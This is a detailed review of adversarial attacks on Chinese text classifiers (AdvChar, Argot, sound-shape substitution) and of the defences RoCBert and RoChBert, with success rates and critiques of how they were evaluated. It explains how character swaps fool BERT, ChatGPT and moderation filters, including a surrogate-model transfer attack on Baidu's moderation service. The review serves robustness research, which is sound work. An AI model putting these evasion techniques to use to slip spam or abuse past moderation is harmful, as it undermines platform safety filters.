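BERT depended heavily on a few characters but was not fragile in general, since random changes hardly ever worked. Wang, Pan and colleagues suspect that it had learned which characters go with which topic instead of what the sentences mean. In one case the program put 庾, a surname, into a crime report, and BERT relabelled the report as entertainment news. In the training data, 庾 had appeared only in entertainment news, as part of a celebrity's name.

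BERT classifiers that the program had never accessed also misclassified many of the altered texts. Accuracy on the untargeted texts was 57% for headlines and 55% for WeChat descriptions. Accuracy on the targeted texts was lower, at 49% and 14%, but those texts also contained more changes. An attacker can therefore train a classifier, alter texts until it misclassifies them, and send those texts to someone else's filter.

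AdvChar does not require a replacement character to look or sound like the original. The researchers expected characters with nearby vectors to be close in meaning, but in one printed example 教师 ("teacher") becomes 蔚师. 蔚 resembles 教 in neither shape nor sound, so a reader can only guess the word from context. Many of these changes are therefore not character variation in the usual sense, and they are better evidence of BERT's reliance on single characters than of what would work for a spammer.

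### Argot: changes that a reader can undo

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Argot*, started from what Chinese readers can recover. Their program, Argot, receives only the classifier's label and confidence scores. It cuts the text into words, ranks them by deleting each in turn, and tries five kinds of change on each important word:

- **Sound:** a word with the same pinyin, or one that differs by a common confusion such as *an* for *ang* or *s* for *sh*.
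- **Shape:** a look-alike character.
- **Splitting:** the components written separately, but only for characters with parts side by side or with one part half enclosing the other.
- **Shuffling:** the characters of a word in a different order.
- **Synonyms:** another word from a dictionary of synonyms.

To find look-alikes, Argot breaks a character into its components and replaces, removes or adds one. Changing the left component of 很 ("very"), for example, gives 狠 ("ruthless"), 恨 ("hate") or 根 ("root"). Argot discards combinations that are not real characters. A neural network trained on 16,008 pairs of similar characters then compares images of the rest with the original, and Argot uses the most similar one. In one example, replacing 很 with 狠 in a review that begins "very good" changed the classifier's output from positive to negative. The two characters are also both pronounced hěn, so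 a reader can recover the original from either its shape or its sound.

If Argot has worked through all the important words without success, it starts another round from the most damaging version so far, so changes can accumulate when a classifier is hard to fool.

The first tests used older networks instead of BERT. On reviews of hotels, books and electronics, Argot succeeded against 94% to almost 100% of texts, depending on the network, and changed 9% to 14% of the characters. Targeted attacks on news articles were harder when the topics were far apart. One network classified education news as society news in 99% of cases after Argot changed 18% of the characters. To get education news classified as sports, Argot had to change 37% of the characters, and it succeeded in 84% of cases. Overall, the most common changes were based on sound.

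Fooling networks that read whole words took fewer changes than fooling those that read single characters. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Automatic Generation of Adversarial Readable Chinese Texts* that an altered word is often missing from a word-based model's vocabulary, while a character-based model can still read the unchanged characters. Chinese BERT reads characters, which should make it harder to attack.

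In the same article, a longer version of the Argot study, Argot fooled the standard Chinese BERT on 81.5% of texts, but had to change 37% of the characters, about three times as many as for the older networks. Three other BERT-type models gave similar results. ChineseBERT, whose character vectors include information about sound and shape, was slightly harder to fool. Argot succeeded on 77.0% of texts and changed 39% of the characters.

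The researchers also added vectors for sound or shape to one of the older networks, but these helped little. Sound vectors lowered the success rate of sound-only attacks from 70.1% to 65.4%, and shape vectors lowered the success rate of shape-only attacks from 80.1% to 77.7%. TextShield's character vectors had raised accuracy on disguised texts by about 25 percentage points or more. But users had written those texts without access to the defended model, whereas Argot could keep querying its target until an attack succeeded.

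Argot was much weaker when it could not query the target. Liu, Zhang and colleagues used it to alter 300 spam text messages, then submitted them to the moderation service of the Chinese company Baidu. About 30% got through.

### Borrowed English attacks and a better search

Researchers had already developed many attacks for English, and Liu, Cai and Qi tested whether these would work in Chinese. They replaced the English components with Chinese ones. One attack took synonyms from HowNet, a dictionary that describes words by their basic units of meaning. Another used a language model to fill in a masked word. For comparison, they added two attacks of their own, one using same-sounding characters and one using look-alikes, and a composite that tried all four kinds of replacement.

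They also required each altered text to stay similar in meaning to the original, as measured by a sentence encoder, a model that turns a whole text into one vector. The two texts' vectors needed a cosine similarity above 0.9. The table shows the results against a BERT classifier for shopping reviews. Four volunteers rated 30 altered texts from each attack, all made with the similarity limit, for fluency and how well they kept the original meaning.

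| Attack | Success without limit | Success with limit | Characters changed, with limit | Meaning (1–5) | Fluency (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 81.2% | 56.5% | 28% | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Masked word | 53.7% | 48.0% | 29% | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Same sound | 74.1% | 49.6% | 38% | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Look-alike | 43.2% | 31.0% | 37% | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| All four | 96.0% | 87.5% | 32% | 3.1 | 2.9 |

Look-alikes were the least successful replacement, both here and on news texts, where they succeeded about 60% of the time. This may be because the attack picked from characters that share a component with the original, and a character usually has fewer good look-alikes than a word has synonyms. Synonyms were the most successful single method on reviews, but volunteers rated them lowest. Liu, Cai and Qi explain that BERT already copes with common synonyms, so the attack succeeds mainly with remote ones that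 don't fit the sentence.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Immune-based Sound-Shape Code Substitution for Adversarial Chinese Text Attacks*, tried to find replacements that match the original character in both sound and shape. They describe each character with an eleven-symbol code. Four symbols cover pronunciation, and the other seven cover the layout of the components, the strokes at the corners and the number of strokes. For example, the codes of 骛 ("rush about") and 鹜 ("duck") are 5J04218127C and 5J04218127E. Both characters are pronounced wù and share their upper part, and their codes differ only in the last symbol, because 骛 has 12 strokes and 鹜 has 14. The program measures the longest stretch that two codes share and uses the closest matches as replacements.

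Its search method also differs. A fixed ranking can go out of date, because changing one word can make another more or less important. The new program instead keeps 40 altered versions of a text and improves them for up to 30 rounds. It scores each version by

*S* = 1 − *P*(correct answer) − λρ,

where ρ is the share of the 40 versions that nearly duplicate it and λ is set to 0.5. The penalty keeps the program from settling on one idea too early. In each round, the better half of the versions undergo further random changes, and the worse half copy some of their words from the best version found so far. Wang, Yang and colleagues call this an immune algorithm, after the way a body selects and varies its antibodies.

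The tests compared the new attack with the composite attack from *Expanding Scope*, Argot and three attacks designed for English, using six kinds of model and up to five datasets. On average, the new attack succeeded on 97.3% of texts and changed 12.3% of the characters. The composite attack succeeded on 95.0% and changed 17.9% of the characters, while Argot succeeded on 94.7% and changed 14.9%.

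Most of the gain came from the search method. With an ordinary ranking by deletion, the attack using the sound-shape code succeeded against BERT on 88.3% of ChnSentiCorp reviews and changed 23.2% of the characters. Argot did better on the same model and dataset, succeeding on 90.4% of reviews and changing 19.4% of the characters. When the sound-shape code was used with the immune algorithm instead, the success rate was 96.2% and only 13.4% of the characters were changed. The sound-shape replacements may still be easier to read than Argot's, but no test with readers settled that.

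Retraining a model on altered texts gives partial protection. Liu, Cai and Qi fine-tuned their BERT classifier on altered reviews, and the composite attack's success rate fell from 87.5% to 60.3%. Wang, Yang and colleagues got a similar drop on shopping reviews after adding 500 altered texts to the training data, but their attack also still succeeded more than half the time.

### From BERT to ChatGPT

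Large language models were more robust, though most of the evidence comes from texts that researchers wrote to attack other models. Wang, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4 300 news texts that BERT had misclassified, 100 from each of three attacks. GPT-4 misclassified 17 of the texts from Argot, 16 from the composite attack and 20 from their own attack. They set aside some of the apparent successes because the alteration had obviously changed the meaning.

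Zhang Yunting and colleagues (2025), in *中文对抗攻击下的ChatGPT鲁棒性评估* ("Evaluating ChatGPT's robustness under Chinese adversarial attacks"), used nine attacks that rank words by importance. They converted each attack's success rate into a robustness score, and ChatGPT's score on news and sentiment classification was nearly 20% higher than Chinese BERT's. This does not mean that 20% fewer attacks succeeded. The most effective attack still fooled ChatGPT more than 40% of the time.

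Language may also affect how well an attack works. In *ChatGPT in threefold* (2025), the same attack method, CGT, had little effect on ChatGPT in English but succeeded on more than 30% of texts in a Chinese dataset. All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier.

### Does the meaning survive?

Some of the printed examples break the rule that an alteration must leave the correct answer unchanged. AdvChar changed 债市 ("bond market") to 港市 ("Hong Kong market") in a headline, and BERT changed its label from financial news to stock news. The headline still mentions bonds at the start, but the new label is no longer clearly wrong. In another headline, 15比7 ("15 to 7") became 1568 7, and BERT classified a basketball story as lottery news.

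Attacks that replace whole words can also change a text's meaning. One hotel review in *Expanding Scope* complains that there is no Wi-Fi (没有Wi-Fi), and the masked-word attack changed this to "use Wi-Fi" (使用Wi-Fi). The classifier's label then changed from negative to positive, which is partly reasonable because the edit had removed one of the guest's complaints. The English translation printed with the altered review still includes the complaint.

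Character variation has an advantage in preserving meaning. Readers who see 狠 ("ruthless") in place of 很 ("very") still understand "very good", but they will take a wrong synonym literally. Consistent with this, volunteers in *Expanding Scope* rated same-sounding and similar-looking characters as keeping the meaning better than synonyms or masked words, even though the character changes altered more of the text.

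All three reader tests were small, and each made the task easier in some way.

| Attack | Readers | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvChar | 10 students | Chose between the correct label and a wrong one, without the original | 80% correct on 50 altered texts, 84% on 50 unaltered ones |
| Argot | 25 volunteers | Judged 50 altered texts next to the originals | 84% found them readable, 91% gave the same label |
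| *Expanding Scope* | 4 volunteers | Rated 30 texts from each attack for meaning and fluency | Averages from 2.9 to 4.4 out of 5 for meaning |

The AdvChar study tested readers only on WeChat account descriptions, and they could score 50% by guessing. With about three of 94 characters changed, enough text remained to show what an account was about. A 20-character headline would give readers less context. The study also asked readers only for the topic, which can be obvious even if they can't make out a name or a number.

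Argot's volunteers could see the original text. Anyone who has just read 年 ("year") will see what 碾 ("roller") stands for, but the recipient of an altered message doesn't have the original. The 2022 article reports the same reader test again, with no separate test for the texts that fooled BERT, so the 84% comes from a test of 50 texts that predates the BERT experiments. In those experiments, Argot changed more than a third of the characters. Yang and colleagues changed a smaller share and still had to discard some sentences as too hard to read.

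For their main results, Wang, Yang and colleagues used two automatic measures instead of human readers. One was BERTScore, which compares two texts by the vectors that a BERT model gives their tokens. The other was how predictable the altered text was to another language model, GPT-2. Zhang Yunting and colleagues likewise measured fluency with a formula to avoid the cost of human judges.

Automatic similarity measures are a poor substitute for human ratings here, because the models they use can't access the shapes of characters either. These measures can reject a harmless look-alike and accept a synonym that spoils the sentence. The synonyms in *Expanding Scope* had all passed the similarity limit, but volunteers gave them the lowest marks for meaning on reviews.

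### Why the success rates do not line up

It is tempting to rank the attacks by success rate, but the figures for BERT come from different conditions.

| Attack on BERT | Texts | Success rate | Characters changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvChar | WeChat descriptions | 100% | about 3% |
| Argot, original researchers | Reviews | 81.5% | 37% |
| Argot, rerun by Wang, Yang and colleagues | ChnSentiCorp reviews | 90.4% | 19% |
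| Composite attack, with similarity limit | Shopping reviews | 87.5% | 32% |
| Sound-shape code | ChnSentiCorp reviews | 96.2% | 13% |

AdvChar's modification rate is tiny partly because it has access to the model and can use characters that look nothing like the original. The two results for Argot differ by nine points in success and by almost half in the number of changes, although both involve reviews and a standard Chinese BERT. The reviews, fine-tuning and program details all differed, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of them.

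The modification limit matters most when comparing success rates. Zhang, Liu and colleagues lowered Argot's limit in steps from 45% of the characters to 15%, and its success rate fell against every classifier. An attack with 90% success and no limit might therefore do worse than one with 80% if both could change only a tenth of the text. Average modification rates can also mislead. Argot's covers only the texts on which it succeeded, so a text that resists every change lowers the success rate but doesn't affect the average. A second attack that fools the same text after heavy alteration would have a higher success rate but would appear to need more changes.

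Wang, Yang and colleagues came closest to a fair comparison because they ran all six attacks on the same models and datasets, but they set no common limit on changes or queries. Argot queried the classifier 221 times per text on average and the composite attack 164 times, while their own attack needed 3,707 queries. A spammer who made a hundred test posts a day would need more than a month to disguise one advertisement with their attack.

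## RoCBert: pre-training on altered sentences

Fine-tuning on altered reviews made the BERT classifier in *Expanding Scope* harder to fool, but the strongest attack still worked more than half the time. Fine-tuning also requires labelled examples, which are scarce for many tasks. RoCBert, a model from WeChatAI, the research group of the Chinese messaging app WeChat, uses altered text in pre-training, which needs no labels. A program alters ordinary sentences, and the model learns to give each altered sentence almost the same vector as its original. Developers can then fine-tune RoCBert on unaltered examples, like any other BERT model. WeChatAI also wanted to avoid the errors and delay of a separate spelling corrector.

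### Nine kinds of change, sometimes stacked

The program that alters the sentences can make nine kinds of change. Most of the examples below use the name 科比 ("Kobe").

| Change | Example | How the program makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 科比 → 克比 | Picks a random character with the same pinyin, ignoring tone |
| Shape | 科比 → 科此 | Uses a table of similar characters |
| Splitting | 科比 → 禾斗匕匕 | Uses a dictionary with 17,803 ways to split characters |
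| Synonym | 科比 → 我科 ("my Kobe") | Replaces only nouns and adjectives |
| Pinyin | 科比 → kebi | Leaves out the tone marks |
| Look-alike symbol | kebi → keb1 | Uses a Unicode list of confusable symbols |
| Insertion | 精神 → 精神九 | Adds a random character |
| Swap | 学习 → 习学 | Exchanges two neighbours |
| Deletion | 精神 → 神 | Removes a character |

For a sentence of *n* characters, the program draws a number from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.15*n* or 1, whichever is larger. It rounds the result and changes that many characters, with a minimum of one. For the nine-character Kobe sentence, the mean is 1.35, so the program would change one character a little over half the time, two about a third of the time, and three or more about one time in eight. WeChatAI chose 15% because human annotators found it was the highest share of characters that could be changed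 without making sentences harder to read.

The program prefers characters in informative words. It deletes each word in turn and measures how much this raises the loss, or prediction error, of a separate language model. A character *c* in the word *w* then has the probability

*p*(*c*) = exp(*L*<sub>*w*</sub>) / (|*w*| · Σ<sub>*v*</sub> exp(*L*<sub>*v*</sub>)),

where *L*<sub>*w*</sub> is the rise in loss after deleting *w*, |*w*| is the number of characters in *w*, and the sum runs over all words in the sentence. Suppose the rise is 2 for 科比, 1 for 精神 ("spirit") and 快乐 ("joy"), and 0 for 带来 ("brings") and the particle 的. The program would then pick each character of 科比 with a probability of 25%, but 的 with only 7%.

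A changed character can be changed again. The chance of this is 30% after each change, so 21% of the selected characters are changed exactly twice and 9% three or more times. For example, 比 can become "bi" and then "b1". The nickname 我科 (wǒ kē) can become 蜗壳 (wō ké, "snail shell"), which sounds almost the same.

Not every change preserves the meaning. If the program deletes 不 ("not"), RoCBert learns to treat two sentences with opposite meanings as equivalent.

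### Vectors for sound and shape

RoCBert has three vectors for each character: an ordinary one from the lookup table, one for sound and one for shape. The sound vector is the sum of the vectors for the letters in the character's pinyin. Both 比 and 笔 are pronounced "bi", so both get the vector for b plus the vector for i. Addition ignores the order of the letters, so "an" and "na" have the same sum, but few Mandarin syllables differ only in letter order.

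For the shape vector, the system draws the character as a 32-by-32-pixel image in a common font. ResNet18, an existing image-recognition network, turns the image into a list of numbers, and a matrix converts this list into the vector. ResNet18 stays fixed, but the matrix gets its own training before the main pre-training starts. This training moves each character's vector closer to those of its altered forms and further from those of other characters. For a split character, the system adds the vectors of the two parts, so the sum for 禾 and 斗 should end up close to the vector for 科.

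The model then has to combine the three vectors. ChineseBERT merges its sound and shape information with the ordinary vectors before the first layer. RoCBert waits until an early layer has processed the sentence, and then computes

*H*′ = (*w*<sub>1</sub>*H* + *w*<sub>2</sub>*P* + *w*<sub>3</sub>*V*) / (*w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> + *w*<sub>3</sub>).

Here *H* is the character's vector in that layer, *P* is its sound vector and *V* is its shape vector. The weights depend partly on *H*, which already contains information from the surrounding characters. For example, the meaning of 此 ("this") does not fit in 科此的精神, so the model can give more weight to the character's shape. The standard-sized model combines the vectors in layer 1 and the large model in layer 3.

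### Pulling a sentence and its altered form together

RoCBert learns from altered sentences through a contrastive loss, a measure of error that falls as matching items become more similar than non-matching ones. During training, the model processes a batch of sentences together with their altered forms. For the sentence *s*<sub>*i*</sub> and its altered form *s*′<sub>*i*</sub>, the loss is

*L*(*i*) = −log [ exp(sim(*s*<sub>*i*</sub>, *s*′<sub>*i*</sub>) / τ) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(sim(*s*<sub>*i*</sub>, *s*′<sub>*j*</sub>) / τ) ].

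Here sim is the cosine similarity between two sentence vectors, the sum runs over the whole batch, and τ is a constant that WeChatAI set to 0.01. The formula compares each original sentence with all the altered ones, as in MindNLP's *roc_bert*, a version of the code for another software framework. WeChatAI's printed formula sums over the original sentences instead, so it compares *s*<sub>*i*</sub> with itself.

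An invented batch contains the Kobe sentence, a weather report and a recipe. The table shows how similar the original Kobe sentence is to each altered sentence at three points in training.

| Stage | Altered Kobe sentence | Altered weather report | Altered recipe | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 2.13 |
| Later | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Late | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.50 | almost 0 |

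Dividing the early similarities by 0.01 gives 76, 78 and 60. The fraction in the formula is then *e*<sup>76</sup> / (*e*<sup>76</sup> + *e*<sup>78</sup> + *e*<sup>60</sup>), or about 0.12, and the loss, its negative logarithm, is 2.13. Raising the first similarity by only 0.04 cuts the loss to 0.13, because the small τ magnifies differences. Without the other sentences in the batch, the model could minimise the loss by giving every sentence the same vector.

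RoCBert also trains on BERT's usual masked-word task, and the contrastive and masked-word losses are weighted equally. It learns about whole sentences from the contrastive loss and about single words from the masked-word loss.

### Three attacks on five tasks

WeChatAI fine-tuned RoCBert and five other Chinese models on unaltered examples, then tested them with three attacks that could change up to 20% of the characters, more than the 15% that annotators had found readable. The attacks were ADV, the program that altered RoCBert's pre-training sentences; TextFooler, originally an English attack, which replaces important words with synonyms; and Argot. The table shows accuracy on ChnSentiCorp reviews.

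| Model | Unaltered | ADV | TextFooler | Argot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, standard size | 91.16% | 58.57% | 62.29% | 46.65% |
| ChineseBERT, standard size | 91.01% | 60.07% | 65.73% | 47.78% |
| MacBERT, standard size | 91.33% | 59.72% | 63.18% | 44.34% |
| RoCBert, standard size | 91.45% | 81.62% | 83.11% | 68.40% |
| MacBERT, large | 92.05% | 55.92% | 45.75% | 41.83% |
| RoCBert, large | 92.58% | 83.17% | 85.74% | 69.40% |

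The Argot attack turned about 55% of large MacBERT's correct answers into wrong ones, but only 25% of large RoCBert's. MacBERT is an improved Chinese BERT with no special protection against altered characters, and its large version did worse than its standard version under all three attacks. Large RoCBert has 48 layers, twice as many as a typical large BERT, but the extra layers can't explain its lead, because the standard-sized models have a similar gap.

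ADV uses the same look-alike table and splitting dictionary as the pre-training, which gives RoCBert an unfair advantage. TextFooler and Argot are fairer because they choose words according to their effect on the model under attack, but TextFooler does not test character variation. All five of Argot's kinds of change have a counterpart among the nine in pre-training. The results therefore don't show how RoCBert would handle a new kind of alteration, although WeChatAI describes these experiments as tests against unknown attacks.

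RoCBert's largest gain also came on the reviews. ChineseBERT came second on all five tasks under the Argot attack, and the table compares the two models at the standard size. In CSL, the model judges whether a set of keywords fits the abstract of a scientific paper. CMNLI uses the same sentence-pair task as OCNLI.

| Task | Training examples | ChineseBERT, unaltered | RoCBert, unaltered | ChineseBERT, Argot | RoCBert, Argot |
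|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChnSentiCorp | 2,000 | 91.01% | 91.45% | 47.78% | 68.40% |
| CSL | 20,000 | 81.77% | 83.83% | 53.79% | 63.07% |
| AFQMC | 34,000 | 73.77% | 75.48% | 52.41% | 62.16% |
| TNEWS | 50,000 | 57.65% | 58.64% | 50.27% | 52.21% |
| CMNLI | 390,000 | 81.42% | 81.27% | 47.15% | 55.17% |

On TNEWS news headlines, RoCBert led ChineseBERT by only 1.9 points under the Argot attack, and it led by half that much on unaltered text. MacBERT fell to 41.94% under the attack, so ChineseBERT had most of RoCBert's protection on this task without training on altered sentences.

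WeChatAI also added a spelling corrector to whichever rival model had the highest clean accuracy on each task. The corrector helped only slightly, and on CMNLI it lowered accuracy under ADV. Correctors of this type replace characters one for one, so they can't merge 禾斗 back into 科.

Adversarial training, which here means adding altered examples to the fine-tuning data, helped the rival models much more, but those examples came from the same attack used in the test. RoCBert did about as well without seeing any such examples, and better with the same extra training.

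### Which parts of the design matter

WeChatAI trained smaller versions of RoCBert on a million texts, changing one part of the design at a time to find out which parts mattered. The table shows their accuracy on TNEWS.

| Version | Unaltered | TextFooler | Argot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete design | 55.38% | 47.72% | 44.59% |
| Masked-word loss only | 54.63% | 38.63% | 33.75% |
| Contrastive loss only | 54.97% | 41.80% | 39.25% |
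| Pinyin and other non-Chinese text in multi-letter tokens | 55.40% | 38.19% | 35.67% |
| No separate training for shape vectors | 53.29% | 44.42% | 40.08% |
| No shape vectors | 53.35% | 45.45% | 41.86% |
| No sound vectors | 54.71% | 46.02% | 42.08% |
| Vectors combined in layer 0 | 55.10% | 47.46% | 44.27% |
| Vectors combined in layer 10 | 54.25% | 46.20% | 43.56% |

Removing the contrastive loss lowered the score under Argot by almost 11 points, while removing the shape vectors lowered it by less than 3. Evidently the model needs training that rewards the use of information about shape and sound, as well as the information itself. The contrastive loss, in turn, needed sentences with realistic alterations. WeChatAI also tried SimCSE, which makes two versions of a sentence by randomly switching off parts of the network, but it rarely helped.

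Adding shape vectors lowered accuracy when the vectors had no training of their own. Sound vectors hardly benefited from such training, probably because the model can easily learn them from a few letters.

Splitting pinyin into multi-letter tokens was almost as harmful as removing the contrastive loss. These tokens are built from clean text, so changing one letter can produce a completely different set of tokens. The full model reads pinyin one letter at a time, so "keb1" still shares three letters with "kebi".

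The choice of layer made little difference. Layer 1 scored 0.3 points higher than layer 0 under Argot, which is less than the sampling error of about half a point on a test of 10,000 headlines. All these figures come from the task on which RoCBert gained least, so its parts may matter more on other tasks.

### Evasions written by people

Another test used messages from an online chat platform whose users disguise advertisements, pornography and abuse to get past its filter. Annotators labelled 50,000 messages and found 2,000 toxic ones, of which 90% were disguised. WeChatAI added 2,000 random harmless messages and used 80% of the total for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing.

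| Model, standard size | Accuracy | Precision | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.11% | 87.12% | 81.35% |
| ChineseBERT | 85.52% | 87.29% | 81.36% |
| ERNIE-Gram | 85.94% | 87.43% | 81.38% |
| RoCBert | 87.10% | 89.26% | 83.14% |

RoCBert scored 1.16 points higher than ERNIE-Gram, another Chinese BERT-type model. The described split leaves only about 400 test messages, so the two models differ by about five messages. RoCBert's accuracy of 87.1% has a standard error of √(0.871 × 0.129 / 400), or 1.7 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 84% to 90%.

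Both models classified the same messages, so it is better to compare them only on the messages where they disagreed. At best for RoCBert, they disagreed on exactly five and RoCBert was right about all of them. Two equally good models would split five disagreements 5–0, in either direction, one time in 16. With more disagreements, a lead of five would be weaker evidence still. The large version led by 1.19 points, but it was tested on the same few hundred messages.

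A separate set of fraudulent and other toxic messages provides somewhat better support. *Enhance Robustness of Language Models Against Variation Attack through Graph Integration* (Xiong, Qing and colleagues, 2024) reports an F1 score of 0.859 for RoCBert, compared with 0.847 for MacBERT and 0.828 for BERT-wwm, another Chinese BERT. This test also had only about 400 messages, and 90% of the toxic ones were disguised. RoCBert is probably a little better than ordinary models at recognising real disguises, but how much better is uncertain.

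WeChatAI attributes the small differences on the chat messages to the training data. All the models had learned from disguised messages during fine-tuning for this task, but only from unaltered text for the other five. A company that already has many labelled examples of disguised messages may therefore gain little from switching to RoCBert.

The mix of messages also makes the test easier than real moderation. Nearly all the toxic messages were disguised, and randomly chosen harmless ones seldom are, so a model could do well by treating any strange spelling as toxic. Half the test messages were toxic, compared with 4% of the 50,000 the annotators labelled. Judging by its scores, RoCBert flagged about one in ten harmless messages. At that rate, roughly three quarters of its flags on the original mix would be false alarms, unless the platform set a stricter threshold.

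### The cost, and whether the protection lasts

WeChatAI pre-trained RoCBert on two terabytes of text with 64 Nvidia V100 graphics processors. The standard version took 600,000 training steps of about 4,000 texts each, or about 2.4 billion texts counting repeats. Few moderation teams could afford to repeat this pre-training whenever users invent a new kind of alteration.

The finished model is available to download, but it may differ from the one in the experiments. By default, the WeChatAI release joins the three vectors before the first layer. In the small-scale trials, joining them there lowered the score under Argot by less than a point. The documentation's sample output also implies a vocabulary of 21,128 tokens, the same as Google's Chinese BERT, while the model in the experiments had 16,224.

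Other researchers have questioned whether the protection survives fine-tuning. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) wrote in *RoChBert* that it "may not be maintained in the downstream tasks", and Xiong and colleagues repeated the objection almost word for word. The concern is plausible because fine-tuning on unaltered examples changes the model's weights without rewarding it for keeping a sentence close to its altered form. But both teams were proposing rival methods, and Zhang and colleagues did not test RoCBert.

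WeChatAI's results count against the strongest version of the objection, because every test took place after fine-tuning. On CMNLI, RoCBert led by 8 points under Argot after fine-tuning on 390,000 examples. Its largest lead, more than 20 points, came on ChnSentiCorp, where WeChatAI deliberately used only 2,000 training examples, while Zhang and colleagues used 9,600 from the same dataset. The lead might have been smaller with the full training set, but the five tasks differ in too many ways to show whether more fine-tuning weakens the protection.

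Xiong and colleagues fine-tuned RoCBert again and found much smaller leads over MacBERT. The table compares the two studies' results for standard-sized models under Argot.

| Task | Study | MacBERT | RoCBert | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TNEWS | WeChatAI | 41.9 | 52.2 | 10.3 |
| TNEWS | Xiong and colleagues | 51.5 | 51.8 | 0.3 |
| AFQMC | WeChatAI | 50.8 | 62.2 | 11.4 |
| AFQMC | Xiong and colleagues | 61.5 | 62.1 | 0.6 |

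WeChatAI reported accuracy and Xiong and colleagues reported F1 scores, here multiplied by 100, so the figures are only roughly comparable. RoCBert's scores are nearly the same in both studies, but MacBERT's are about ten points higher in the later one. RoCBert's lead shrank mainly because Argot did less damage to MacBERT. This may be because Xiong and colleagues allowed fewer changes per text, or made the altered texts once and reused them for every model.

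The retest still gives little sign that RoCBert has special protection against Argot. On TNEWS, RoCBert and BERT-wwm each lost 4.4 points, and on AFQMC RoCBert lost 8.3 points while BERT-wwm lost 9.5. RoCBert held up better when Xiong and colleagues replaced characters using their own variation graph, losing 1.3 points on TNEWS compared with BERT-wwm's 3.4. Neither study tested the same model at several points during fine-tuning, which would show directly whether the protection fades. Fine-tuning can also strengthen the protection, as WeChatAI's adversarial training did, and the graph-based method CHANGE later made RoCBert more robust.

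## RoChBert: adding a character graph during fine-tuning

RoChBert, a second defence from 2022 that is easily confused with RoCBert, starts from a pre-trained BERT and changes only the fine-tuning, which avoids the computation of pre-training. Zhang and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and Alibaba, link similar characters in a graph, feed vectors from the graph into the classifier, and train it on altered copies of the task's own examples. Some of the team had worked on AdvGraph or on the attack program Argot, and RoChBert borrows from both.

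### Why 微 resembled 徵 but not 薇

AdvGraph measured similarity in shape with a neural network that compares small images of characters, so the result depends on where each component sits in the image. The network scores 微 ("tiny") and 徵 ("levy") as similar because both have three parts side by side, and the left and right parts are the same. It scores 微 and 薇, a character common in women's names, as dissimilar. 薇 is 微 with the grass component 艹 on top. A reader sees the whole of 微 in it, but 微 has to fit into the lower part of the square, so few of its lines stay where they were.

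Zhang and colleagues correct this with the kind of stroke code used in StoneSkipping, where 1 is a horizontal stroke, 2 a vertical one, 3 a left-falling one, 4 a dot or right-falling one, and 5 a bent one. The new measure uses the longest common substring, which is the longest unbroken run of digits that two codes share, wherever it occurs in the characters.

| Character | Stroke code | Longest run shared with 微 |
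|---|---|---|
| 微 | 3322521353134 | |
| 薇 | 1223322521353134 | 13 strokes |
| 徵 | 332252111213134 | 7 strokes |

The code for 薇 is 122, for the grass component, followed by the complete code for 微. The run of code that 微 shares with 徵 ends in the middle of the character, where 微 has 几 and 徵 has 王.

But stroke codes record the type of each stroke and not its length or position, so 工 ("work") and 土 ("earth") have the same code, 121. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept the image network and combined its distance with the length of the shared run in a single score. They calculated this score only for plausible pairs, which they took from AdvGraph, StoneSkipping and Argot's search for look-alikes. In the graph, they linked the pairs that scored above a threshold.

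The finished graph has 109,706 edges and 7,707 characters, compared with the 3,000 characters that Zhang and colleagues give for AdvGraph. Of the edges, 32,894 link characters that sound similar and 81,108 link characters that look similar. These counts exceed the total by 4,296, presumably because some pairs, such as 微 and 薇, are similar in both ways. A character has about 28 neighbours on average, roughly a tenth as many as in StoneSkipping's graph.

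### Where the graph enters the model

As in AdvGraph, the node2vec method turns the graph into one vector per character. RoChBert then freezes these vectors during fine-tuning. Otherwise the training examples might move the vectors for 比 and 此 apart again, because the two characters mean different things.

For a text of *l* characters, BERT's last layer produces *l* vectors, written together as *H*<sub>1</sub>. The graph vectors of the same characters, *H*<sub>2</sub>, go through a separate Transformer layer *T*<sub>1</sub>, the kind of layer from which BERT is built. RoChBert joins the results end to end and compresses them into a single vector:

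*H*<sub>3</sub> = **W**<sup>⊤</sup>*T*<sub>1</sub>(*H*<sub>2</sub>) + **b**.

It attaches a copy of *H*<sub>3</sub> to each of BERT's vectors, and a second Transformer layer mixes the two:

*H*<sub>4</sub> = *T*<sub>2</sub>(*H*<sub>1</sub> ⊕ *H*<sub>3</sub>′).

Here *H*<sub>3</sub>′ stands for the *l* copies and ⊕ for joining vectors. A classifier then turns *H*<sub>4</sub> into a label.

Every position thus receives the same summary of the whole text's graph vectors. Zhang and colleagues chose a summary because many symbols have no graph vector, including letters, digits, punctuation and rare characters. The drawback is that the graph vector of 此 is never combined directly with BERT's own vector for 此. The graph information also arrives late, after the whole of BERT has processed 此 as "this", whereas RoCBert combines shape with meaning in an early layer. Fine-tuning can adjust BERT to compensate,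 but only with the examples available for the task. In CHANGE, Xiong and colleagues later used a graph to build extra training tasks.

### Training on unfinished attacks

Suppose a classifier is 95% confident that a hotel review is positive, and an attack program makes four successive changes to the review that lower this confidence to 88%, 71%, 54% and 38%. Ordinary adversarial training adds only the last version to the training data, while RoChBert adds all four, each with the correct label "positive". The three intermediate texts lowered the classifier's confidence without changing its prediction.

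If the attack fails or has to change too much of the text, RoChBert discards all the altered versions of that text. It stops attacking once it has collected more altered texts than there are originals, then trains on both. Ordinary adversarial training attacked all 9,600 reviews in ChnSentiCorp, while RoChBert needed to attack only 1,653 with TextBugger because each yielded almost six altered versions on average.

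This matters because attacks are slow. The attack program PWWS may try 40 replacements for every word, so attacking a 60-word review can take about 2,500 runs of the classifier. At that rate, the 2,438 reviews that RoChBert needed for PWWS would take about six million runs, and the full training set about 24 million. Zhang and colleagues report how many texts they used but don't report how much time this saved.

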